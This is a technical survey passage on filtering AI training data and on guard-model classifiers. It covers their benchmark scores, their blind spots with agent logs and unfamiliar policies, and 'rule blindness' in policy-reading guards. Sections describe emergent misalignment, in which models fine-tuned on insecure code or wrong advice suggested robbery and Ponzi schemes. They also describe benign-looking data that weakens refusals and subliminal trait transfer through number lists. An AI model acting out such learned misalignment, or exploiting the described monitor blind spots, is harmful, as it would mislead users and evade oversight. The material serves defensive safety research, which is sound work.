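Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than a pretraining corpus, so each example has more influence. O'Brien and colleagues note that in earlier work, even the best protections against tampering withstood only dozens or hundreds of fine-tuning examples. Those tests used deliberate attacks, and the same number of bad examples among thousands of good ones may do less damage, but developers still have reason to look for every bad example.

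Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples, of which 500 are unsafe. A classifier with 90% recall misses 50 of them, which could be enough to matter. Small sets take little compute to check, so the developer can run several guard models and compare their results. If each example has 1,000 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter guard model needs about half a GPU hour to process the whole set.

People can review the flagged examples too. With a false-positive rate of 2%, the classifier flags about 990 harmless examples along with 450 unsafe ones. At a minute each, one person could check them all in 24 hours of work. The same rate on the 410 million documents in O'Brien and colleagues' main corpus would produce about 8 million false positives, which would take about 137,000 hours to review.

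Developers often include unsafe text in fine-tuning data on purpose. Beam's safety training data includes harmful requests and jailbreaks so that the model can learn to refuse them. In some conversations, the earlier turns break Reflection's rules and the model trains only on a safe final answer. A classifier that scored the whole conversation might remove these examples.

Reflection instead filters the answers. A model given the safety policy writes several answers to each request, and a second model discards any that comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Another model then rewrites the reasoning in the remaining answers to remove recitations of the policy. This method avoids mistaking refusals for unsafe data, but neither kind of screening is certain to catch examples that look harmless and still make a model less safe.

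### What removal costs

O'Brien and colleagues say their two-stage filter probably has a high false-positive rate, though they did not measure its precision on the real corpus. The filter removed research on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B, a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, and an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. It also removed a programmers' discussion about protecting software from copying.

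The number of harmless documents removed can be roughly estimated for the word list alone, which removed 8.42% of the main corpus. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier also flagged some of those documents, equal to 0.94% of the corpus. If only these were worth removing, nearly nine in ten of the documents the list removed, or about 31 million, were harmless. Scores on the general tests barely changed, but those tests cover common knowledge, which appears in many other documents. They would probably not show whether a model had become worse at answering questions about a rare infection.

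Some of this knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and giving trusted users a version trained further on the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues propose giving trusted users a database that the filtered model can search. This relies on the weakness they found in filtering, which is that the model can still use information it reads in its prompt. Both approaches require a developer who controls access to the model.

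Deciding what to remove remains a problem. In its account of GRAM, an experimental alternative to filtering, Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content were sometimes easier to jailbreak, even after safety training. When they tested variants of one of these models, filtering did not consistently make the safety training harder to undo. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can show without special knowledge. If they are right, the success of *Deep Ignorance* is little evidence that filtering a corpus with a general moderation classifier would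 work, because the categories of such a classifier mostly concern hate, harassment and violence.

Filters can also remove more text by or about some groups than others. O'Brien and colleagues list cultural bias among the known problems of filtering, citing works that include *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). Perspective's tendency to flag African-American English shows how this could happen. Suppose a dialect makes up 1% of a corpus, and a classifier removes 6% of the documents in that dialect but only 2% of the others. The dialect's share falls from 1% to 0.96%. But if most of the removed documents use reclaimed slurs, the model could lose nearly all its examples of that usage, and measuring the dialect's overall share would not detect the loss.

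Filters can also misjudge text in languages other than English. The *Deep Ignorance* classifier was trained only on English text, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect is why it removed harmless French translation exercises, including one about drought monitoring. An English word list can instead miss dangerous text in another language. The main corpus in *Deep Ignorance* was in English, so the experiment does not show how often either error would occur in a multilingual corpus.

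## Unsafe content the classifier was not trained to recognise

The French exercises that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier removed were unlike its English training examples, and it flagged them by mistake. Unfamiliar text can also cause the opposite error, in which a classifier passes something unsafe. This happens in four main ways:

- The harm has no category in the taxonomy, such as insider trading for a classifier that covers hate and violence.
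- The category exists, but the operator has moved its boundary since training.
- The rule is the same, but the harm appears in a new subject or format, such as a log of an AI agent's actions.
- The text is training data that makes a model less safe, although a reader would see nothing unsafe in it.

Authors can also word a text to avoid detection, which makes any kind of harm harder to catch.

### Harms without a category

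Kang and colleagues ran 19 moderation classifiers on POLY-GUARD, their test set based on real policy documents, in which about half of the texts are unsafe. A program that flags every text would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. The table compares that program with four of the classifiers.

| Classifier | F1 on social media messages | F1 on finance | F1 on code | F1 on the EU AI Act |
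|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text moderation | 0.116 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.621 | 0.585 | 0.390 | 0.053 |
| WildGuard | 0.760 | 0.865 | 0.550 | 0.566 |
| Granite Guardian (3 billion parameters) | 0.711 | 0.904 | 0.638 | 0.679 |
| Flagging every text | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

OpenAI's text moderation service caught none of the unsafe texts about finance, law, code, the EU AI Act or European data protection rules. Its categories don't cover money laundering or insecure code. But missing categories can't be the only cause, because the service also scored just 0.116 on social media messages, where several of its categories apply. Kang and colleagues used its yes-or-no outputs, so it might have caught more with a lower threshold.

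Classifiers with broader taxonomies struggled too. On a test set that is half unsafe, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.667, so a classifier that scores 0.55 does worse than that. None of the 19 classifiers reached 0.667 on code, and only the smaller Granite Guardian did on the EU AI Act, which prohibits practices such as subliminal manipulation.

Developers can extend a classifier's coverage. On texts based on Instagram's rules, Llama Guard's F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 in the first version to 0.692 in the fourth. Its average F1 over 23 categories rose from 0.294 to 0.605.

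Other scores fell, however. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.734 on hate speech, slightly below Llama Guard 3's 0.777. On texts based on European data protection rules, it scored 0.060, down from Llama Guard 2's 0.644. Upgrading a guard model can therefore remove protection that the old version provided, so operators should test the new version on every harm that matters to their product.

### A category whose boundary has moved

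A rule can change while its category keeps the same name. For example, Anthropic's classifiers still have a cybersecurity category, but the company now allows searches for vulnerabilities in source code.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of what happens to a model trained on the old rule. The study uses 62 pairs of images, each made up of an unsafe image and a copy in which an image-editing model changed only the offending detail, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled all the images under five policies, from L1, which permits everything, to L5, which prohibits even a kiss. The share labelled unsafe rises from 0% under L1 to 59% under L5.

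Piao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. The table gives F1 for every policy except L1. No image is unsafe under L1, which makes F1 meaningless, so the table gives accuracy instead.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuned on L1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
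| Fine-tuned on L4 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned on L5 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The model trained on L1 called every image safe, as expected, since every label it received was "safe". Training on L4 lowered the model's score on L5 from 0.70 to 0.58, even though the test prompt included the text of the L5 rules.

Piao and colleagues conclude that existing methods "cannot generalize across policy boundaries", which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. Training on L5 did not lower the score on L4, and it lowered the score on L1 by only about eight images. Fine-tuning doesn't explain the low scores on L2 and L3, because the model scored about as low without it.

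They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct verdicts instead of training it to reproduce model answers. This generally reduced performance on other policies less than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the model also learned less. Reinforcement learning on L5 raised the L5 score only to 0.73, just below the 0.74 that flagging every image would have scored, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.84.

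It is uncertain whether text classifiers behave the same way. Llama Guard's developers varied the list of categories during training so that the model would learn to read it, but Piao and colleagues' single-policy models were trained without this variation.

### Known harms in new subjects

Choi and colleagues compared general classifiers with ExpGuard, their own guard model, on specialised texts about finance, medicine and law. The table shows the F1 scores. The last row gives the scores for a version of ExpGuard that they trained without the specialised examples.

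| Classifier | F1 on prompts | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) | 0.173 | 0.093 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.711 | 0.842 |
| WildGuard | 0.844 | 0.774 |
| Aegis, defensive version | 0.829 | 0.872 |
| ExpGuard | 0.933 | 0.927 |
| ExpGuard without specialised examples | 0.853 | 0.920 |

Technical language hurt some general guard models much more than others. WildGuard scored 0.844 on prompts, close to the 0.887 it scored on its developers' own test set in the same study, whereas ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful prompts.

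On prompts, the specialised examples add eight points to ExpGuard's F1, and without them it does about as well as WildGuard. On answers, they add less than a point, so they can't explain ExpGuard's 15-point lead over WildGuard there. The same pair of models probably wrote the answers in both the training set and the test set, so ExpGuard may lead because it learned their style.

Some of the test labels are also debatable. Choi and colleagues count a question about arbitrage betting, which exploits differences between bookmakers' odds, as harmful, although by their own explanation the practice isn't always illegal. Several of the authors had worked in banking and checked the finance labels, which language models had assigned. Their judgements closely matched the models' labels, with a kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for answers. No specialist checked the labels for medicine or law.

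POLY-GUARD covers more subjects, and classifiers' scores vary widely between them. WildGuard's F1 ranges from 0.865 on finance to 0.550 on code. Granite Guardian does best on finance, human resources and other subjects with formal language, while a classifier built on GPT-4o leads on social media.

Scores also vary between categories within one subject. On the texts based on Instagram's rules, the classifiers averaged 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, which includes posing as someone else.

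### Known harms in a new format

Software agents use a language model to carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a database or an email program. If an agent leaks customer records, the evidence may be a single tool call in a long log. Most guard models were trained on prompts and answers, which look very different from such a log.

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on ATBench, a set of long agent logs. Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 0.073. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.098, compared with 0.66 to 0.86 on ordinary prompts and answers. If at least half of its flags were correct, an F1 of 0.098 means it caught only about 5% of the unsafe logs.

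Specialised guard models had the same weakness outside their own format. PolicyGuard-4B, trained to detect when agents violate written policies, scored 0.876 on its own benchmark and 0.071 on ATBench. Both tests involve agents, so a change in the layout of the logs and the question asked about them may have been enough to cause the drop.

Pham and colleagues then trained the smallest Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases from existing datasets. A language model rewrote the cases in several formats, including conversations and logs of agents working alone or together. The resulting model, UniGuard, scored 0.664 on ATBench. It did about as well as before on prompts and answers, losing an average of 0.35 points.

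The rewritten logs alone don't explain the whole gain, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached only 0.467. UniGuard's training also included a contrastive loss, which pulls the model's internal representations of the same case in different formats closer together and pushes those of different cases apart. Without this loss, a model can learn separate rules for prompts and logs, so learning to detect a harm in one format does little to help it detect the same harm in the other.

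A new format can make detection easier. On POLY-GUARD's code and cybersecurity texts, nearly all the classifiers that worked at all did better on conversations than on isolated requests, by more than five points of F1 on average. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra turns make the user's intention clearer.

### Confident scores far from the training examples

The Qwen3Guard model gave confident scores to agent logs, which were unlike its training data, and those scores were often wrong. A classifier that recognised such text as unfamiliar could pass it to a person instead.

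Pham and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error. They sorted verdicts into groups by the model's confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that were correct:

error = sum over groups of (share of all verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

If the model is 95% confident on average in a group of verdicts but only 46% are correct, the error for that group is 49 points. Qwen3Guard's error was between 2 and 9 points on familiar prompts and answers, but 49 points on ATBench and about 40 points on two test sets with unfamiliar policies.

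The measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but on ATBench the model was almost certainly overconfident. Confidence in a choice between two verdicts can't be below 50%, so an underconfident model could have an error of 49 points only if nearly all its verdicts were right, which is unlikely given the model's F1 of 0.098.

A simplified classifier helps to explain how this happens. Suppose that it uses two numbers to describe each text. The number a measures how much the content resembles a harmful request, and c measures how much the format resembles a computer log. Its score is

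σ(2a − 0.5c)

where σ converts the logit into a number between 0 and 1, as in a linear probe. In ordinary chat, c might stay between −0.5 and 0.5, so it changes the logit by at most 0.25 in either direction. Training then has little reason to correct its weight. A harmful chat message with a = 1 and c = 0 gets a score of 0.88. A log with equally harmful content might have a = 1 and c = 12. Its logit is 2 − 6 = −4, and its score is 0.02.

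The classifier's training data included no safe logs. It learned a boundary between safe and unsafe chat messages, and the log happens to lie far out on the safe side. The score depends on the text's distance from that boundary, not on its distance from the training examples, although methods that compare a text with stored examples do measure that second distance. Real guard models represent text with thousands of numbers and limit how large those numbers can get, so confidence doesn't keep growing with distance, but the usual training loss still doesn't penalise confidence on unfamiliar text.

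Pham and colleagues added a penalty of this kind. It compares the model's confidence in its verdict on a log with the average probability it gives the correct verdict when the same case appears in other formats. If the first is 99% and the second only 70%, for example, the penalty grows with the square of the gap beyond a small margin. They penalised overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence because an operator can send uncertain cases to a reviewer. UniGuard's calibration error on ATBench was 8 points with the penalty and 26 without it, while its F1 hardly changed.

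Overconfidence matters especially in a cascade, where the second classifier never checks what the first one passes. Lowering the first classifier's threshold doesn't help much if an unsafe message scores 0.02, because many harmless messages may score higher.

### What carries over to new content

Guard models can recognise some harms that their labelled examples don't include. The base model, which a developer fine-tunes to make the guard model, has already learned from its training text that a haircut can be a financial term and that phishing resembles fraud. From the labelled examples, it mainly learns which of the things it can already distinguish count as unsafe. It can then score a new text correctly if it represents that text much like a familiar harm.

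ExpGuard's results fit this explanation, since the version trained without specialised examples still scored 0.853 on specialised prompts. UniGuard needed only 1,000 cases to apply much of what Qwen3Guard had learned about prompts to agent logs. It would probably have needed more if it had to learn what was harmful from scratch.

A larger base model should help because it has usually learned more about rare terms and specialised subjects. If a small model represents "obscure high haircuts" as a phrase about hair, no choice of boundary will separate it from harmless questions about hair. The evidence on size is mixed, however:

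- ShieldGemma did better on POLY-GUARD with 9 billion parameters than with 2 billion. Its F1 rose from 0.048 to 0.387 on social media messages and from 0.268 to 0.513 on cybersecurity, but it stayed near zero on finance and law.
- Granite Guardian did slightly worse with 5 billion parameters than with 3 billion, averaging 0.749 against 0.774.
- UniGuard improved a little when Pham and colleagues used base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

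Kang and colleagues also report that Llama Guard 3 averaged 0.485 with 1 billion parameters and 0.423 with 8 billion, and they take this as evidence that smaller models can be better. But the small model's precision works out at about 0.5 in every subject, and its recall is also close to 0.5. Tossing a coin would give almost the same results on a test set that is half unsafe. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about model size, because the small model seems to have learned nothing that applies to these texts.

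Much larger general-purpose models handle new formats better than small guard models do. GPT-5.2 scored 0.665 on ATBench and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.619. Besides being larger, these models have had much broader training, including practice with tools. UniGuard, which has 0.6 billion parameters, matched them after training on the right formats, so a developer who knows which format to expect may gain more by training on examples of it than by using a larger model.

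Fine-tuning can also damage knowledge that would otherwise carry over. Piao and colleagues tested QwenGuard-7B, a guard model for images, which scored 0.85 on its own benchmark but 0.44 on an outside one. When they showed it a picture of a street and asked it to answer with a single letter how many cars were approaching, it wrote a safety assessment of the picture instead. Training had made it too specialised to follow a simple instruction, and a guard model that can't follow instructions is unlikely to apply a new policy well.

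### Training data whose harm does not show in the text

The cases so far involve text that a well-informed person would recognise as unsafe. Training data can also make a model less safe even when no single example looks dangerous.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues described fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. According to Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither secure code nor insecure code with an educational purpose caused it. A classifier that checks only for security flaws would flag the educational examples as well as the ones that caused misalignment.

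Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions for each field, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on each set and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. Both kinds of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, but correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme, among other things.

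Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment on average than training on obviously wrong ones. Models trained on obviously wrong answers gave absurd answers more often, and the scoring counted these as incoherent instead of misaligned, which may explain part of the difference.

A mechanic could spot the wrong car advice, but a moderation classifier would have to check facts to find it, and few taxonomies have a category for bad advice about brakes. Categories such as misinformation or unqualified professional advice might catch some of the wrong answers about health and law. Even then, the label would identify a factual error, not the risk that training on such answers could make a model recommend robbery.

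When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, emergent misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. When the training data mixed right and wrong answers, the effect depended on the proportion of wrong ones. Further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

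Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature, which they call a "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models safer. A developer could use this feature to check a model during training, but it doesn't identify which training examples caused the misalignment.

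### Ordinary examples that weaken refusals

Data can even weaken safety when its answers are correct and helpful. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, studied two public collections of instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly. They used keywords to exclude harmful material and refusals, then looked for the remaining examples that most resembled ten known harmful ones. They compared examples either by the model's internal representation or by the gradient, the direction in which training on an example would change the model. (Data attribution builds on the same idea.)

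Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat fully complied with none of 520 harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 random examples from Alpaca, it complied with 13%. After fine-tuning on the 100 examples with the most similar representations, it complied with 71%, slightly more than the 66% that followed fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples. For Dolly, the gradient method worked better, raising compliance from 8% with random examples to 53%.

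Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics problems. A likely reason is that harmful answers often consist of numbered steps, while refusals usually begin with a sentence of apology or explanation. Training on many lists may make the model more likely to start a list whatever the request, and a refusal becomes less likely once it has written "1.". A moderation classifier is not designed to flag harmless lists such as recipes, and a developer can hardly remove every list from a training set.

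These experiments used extreme conditions and a model that is now old. The model trained on the same 100 examples five times, and none of them were safety examples. A single pass through all of Alpaca led to 35% compliance, about half the rate after training on the 100 examples. He et al. also used keywords to identify harmless examples, so a modern guard model might have flagged a few of the ones they selected.

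### Traits that pass through numbers

In the most extreme case, the training data contains only numbers. Cloud and colleagues called the effect subliminal learning when they reported it in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
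2. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about cats.
4. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

A content classifier would find nothing to flag in a list such as "412, 533, 654", even when training on such lists passes a teacher model's preference for an animal to a student model. A perfect taxonomy wouldn't help, because the list means the same thing whichever animal the teacher preferred. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, point out that this undermines content-based filtering as a safety measure, and note that traits have also passed through code, mathematical reasoning and paraphrased messages. This gives developers who train models on text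 from other models some reason for concern.

The signal seems to lie in a small part of the data. If several teachers with different favourite animals always choose their most likely next token, their lists differ in only a few places. The tokens at those places, called "divergence tokens", made up about 10% of Weckbecker and colleagues' data. Earlier work they cite found that excluding these tokens from training largely prevents the trait from passing on. But finding them requires a comparison between teachers, and a developer who doesn't know what trait to look for is unlikely to have the other teachers.

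Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile and depends on LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's original weights W₀ unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × BA

The rank r sets the size of the small matrices, and α sets the strength of the change. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank of 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

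In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The effect disappeared at very small and very large ranks: the model mentioned wolves in 1.0% of its answers at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. It also disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

The figure also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In both training and the tests that produced the 50.4%, the default prompt told the model that it was Qwen. Without a system prompt, the figure dropped to 12.9%. Most of the effect depended on what the model computed at the word "Qwen".

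These limits are less reassuring for developers who use LoRA, as many do, and keep the same system prompt after training. Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the dependence on LoRA explains those results.

Nief et al. and Weckbecker et al. mainly tested preferences for animals, so their results don't show how easily a dangerous trait would spread. Developers also have few defences against such spread. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) observes that existing prevention methods require knowing which trait the data carries. Weckbecker et al. found that data attribution removed a significant part of the effect in some models but failed in others.

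## Classifiers that read the policy at the time of use

A policy-reading classifier takes the written policy as input along with the text to be classified. An operator can therefore add a missing category of harm or move a category's boundary by editing the policy, whereas an ordinary moderation classifier would have to be retrained on new labelled examples.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier never receives the policy behind its labels, and that even guard models given a list of categories mostly learn from one taxonomy. Developers of policy-reading classifiers instead train on many policies, hoping the model will learn to apply rules that were not in its training data. Many of these classifiers also reason step by step before they answer.

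### A policy, a verdict and an edit

Suppose that a forum for players of a video game wants to remove advice on cheating. ROOST and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (ROOST develops open-source tools for online safety) recommends that a policy include instructions, definitions, criteria and a few examples near the boundary. Leaving out the examples, an invented policy might read:

> Return 1 if the post violates this policy and 0 if it does not.
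> Cheating means gaining an advantage that the game's designers did not intend.
> Violates: posts that explain how to cheat.
> Does not violate: posts that report cheating or complain about it.

A player writes, "In the solo campaign, stand behind the waterfall on level 3. The guards can't see you and the gold keeps coming back." The designers presumably didn't intend to give away unlimited gold, and the post explains how to get it, so the verdict is 1.

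The moderators then decide that tricks in the solo campaign are harmless because they don't disadvantage other players. They add a line to the last part of the policy: "Also allowed: tricks that work only in the solo campaign." The same model should now return 0 for the same post. With an ordinary classifier, the moderators would have to find posts about the solo campaign, change their labels and retrain the model.

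### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of freely downloadable models with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI fine-tuned both from its general-purpose gpt-oss models, using an approach it had developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. The first stage of that tool's training had the model label content under a policy and rewarded it for matching human experts' judgements. Policy-reading classifiers therefore still depend on human labels, but those labels teach a general skill, so an operator doesn't need a new set for each policy.

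The table gives results from OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). In the first test, each model judged a text under several policies at once, and OpenAI counted the answer as correct only if the model got every policy right.

| Model | Correct on all policies | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 test set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
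| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 0.787 | 0.759 |

A score of 46.3% understates the model's accuracy on individual policies. If there were five policies and a model judged each correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies or texts. If there were 1,000 texts, the three-point lead over GPT-5 could well be chance, but the 14-point gain over the original gpt-oss-120b would probably be real. OpenAI also wrote the policies and supplied the labels, which may favour models it trained on similar work.

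The extra training adds 2.5 to about 4 points on the two public sets. These sets cover familiar harms, and much smaller guard models do about as well on them. In tests by Nandwana and colleagues, ShieldGemma scored 0.821 on OpenAI's set and Roblox's guard model scored 0.791 on ToxicChat. The comparison is rough because the models received different instructions.

Wikipedia's rules on vandalism are further from the usual safety categories. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports 90% accuracy for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b under those rules and 86% for the original gpt-oss-20b. The original model evidently had most of the ability to apply an unfamiliar policy before the safety training.

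OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. It also says that reasoning is slow and takes a lot of compute, which makes it hard to apply to everything on a platform. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total compute for safety reasoning.

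### How Roblox Guard and DynaGuard learned from varied policies

Roblox Guard 1.0 is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Nandwana and colleagues fine-tuned on 384,233 examples. They combined three public datasets with synthetic examples and kept each dataset's categories and definitions so that the model would train on several taxonomies. Many examples include a written explanation of the label. The researchers also varied the order of the explanation, label and category in the output to stop the model from depending on one layout.

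Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, varied the rules much more. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, from data protection to discounts, and used language models to expand them to 5,000. They then combined these into 40,000 policies and generated a conversation for each policy. GPT-4o labelled the conversations one rule at a time, because general models are most accurate that way, whereas DynaGuard has to check the whole policy at once. The test set, DynaBench, has 543 examples, and none of its rules appear in the training data.

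The table shows F1 on the two developers' test sets.

| Model | RobloxGuard-Eval | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.035 | 0.131 |
| WildGuard | 0.151 | 0.209 |
| NemoGuard | 0.236 | 0.237 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.555 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4o | 0.663 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 0.701 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 0.796 | not tested |
| DynaGuard-8B | not tested | 0.731 |

About 31% of the examples in RobloxGuard-Eval are unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would score 0.474. Three of the four older guard models scored much lower.

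Roblox Guard's F1 of 0.796 is weak evidence of how well it adapts to new taxonomies, because nearly 174,000 of its training examples came from a process that started with Roblox's own policy. When Nandwana and colleagues trained a version without those examples, its F1 was 0.203. GPT-4o had no special training on Roblox's policy, so its 0.663 is better evidence of what a model can do with an unfamiliar taxonomy. On OpenAI's 2022 test set, whose taxonomy was not in Roblox Guard's training data, the full Roblox Guard model scored 0.703, the lowest of the seven models they compared.

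DynaGuard's result is more relevant because its test rules were new. Hoover and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen3-4B, which scored 0.333 on DynaBench after training on conventional safety datasets alone and 0.754 after training on their varied policies. The varied policies also raised its F1 on WildGuard's test set from 0.410 to 0.680, although they included no list of conventional harms. Training on conventional safety data raised it further, to 0.796.

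Neither model is as fast as a small encoder. Roblox Guard took 870 milliseconds on average to process 770 tokens and write 20.

### Whether the verdict depends on the rule

A model can score well on new policies without using them much. If most conversations that break a rule sound evasive or rude, a model can learn to flag that tone. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a word-counting model on DynaBench without giving it the policy, and it reached an AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random violation above a random compliant text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DynaGuard may still follow the policy, but a high score on DynaBench isn't enough to show that it does.

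A better test changes the rule and leaves the text alone. Sadhu and colleagues built a benchmark that pairs two rules with two scenarios. An invented version about a company's customer records looks like this:

| Scenario | Rule: delete records within 90 days | Rule: keep records for at least 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted after 30 days | Complies | Violates |
| Deleted after 400 days | Violates | Complies |

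A detector that looks only at the scenario or only at the rule gets two of the four cases right. The fast detectors in the study failed this kind of test, while step-by-step reasoning passed it. Sadhu and colleagues call the failure "rule blindness". It is unsurprising in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which never received the rules in these tests, but a guard designed to read the rules also showed it.

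Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) introduced that guard in *LPG* after finding a similar problem in earlier models. They took conversations that broke a policy and removed from the policy only the rule each one broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. They also tested the models with the rules in a different order.

| Model | Verdict changed to "safe" | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered |
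|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% |

DynaGuard had the highest accuracy in the original order but was the worst at adjusting when a rule was removed. When Li and colleagues deleted the whole list of rules, it called nearly everything safe, so it wasn't ignoring the policy altogether. It seems to have used the policy as a reason to look for violations in general, without tying each violation to a rule.

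LPG compresses its reasoning into about ten internal steps that it never writes out. It runs roughly 11 times as fast as the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B and names the rule that a text breaks. Sadhu and colleagues found that LPG cited the right clause 91% to 95% of the time but barely changed its verdict when they replaced that clause with a permissive one. A correct citation therefore doesn't prove that the rule decided the case. gpt-oss-safeguard may avoid this weakness because it reasons step by step, but its explanations also need checking, since OpenAI warns that they can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy.

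Developers can train against rule blindness by giving the same text opposite labels under different policies, so that the text alone no longer predicts the label. *SingGuard* (2026) describes removing, merging and rewording rules, then relabelling each example under the edited policy. *AdaGuard* (2026) uses pairs in which either the rule or an agent's behaviour changes. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, call their version "Contradictory Example Training" and report that, in their own comparison, their 9-billion-parameter model equals or beats frontier models in seven areas of harm. However, accuracy under fixed policies wouldn't show whether the model follows a change to the policy.

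*Jev-Guard* (2026) tested policy edits on a model that received no further training. The model gives two outputs, a choice between "compliant" and "violation" and a separate safety verdict. The edits reversed the correct answer for 30 actions and left it unchanged for another 30. The choice was right both before and after the edit for 21 of the first 30 and all of the second. The safety verdict was right for all of the first 30 but wrong for six of the second. When the researchers cut the data retention limit from 90 days to 30, the choice stayed at "compliant" for all six actions that now broke the rule. Edits to the categories failed when they required the model to draw a new distinction.

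An operator who edits a policy should therefore test it on some texts whose verdict should change and some whose verdict should stay the same. A few dozen labelled texts may be enough to expose these failures, and labelling them takes far less work than labelling a training set.

### Wording and length

Verdicts can also change when a rule is reworded but its meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an agent that tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the terms of service. Claude Haiku judged this unsafe when the rule used "must not" and safe when it used "is prohibited from". This is a single case, and some models give different answers when asked the same question twice, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. In another case, GPT-5.4-mini correctly changed its verdict on a borderline marketing email when a lenient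 policy replaced a strict one.

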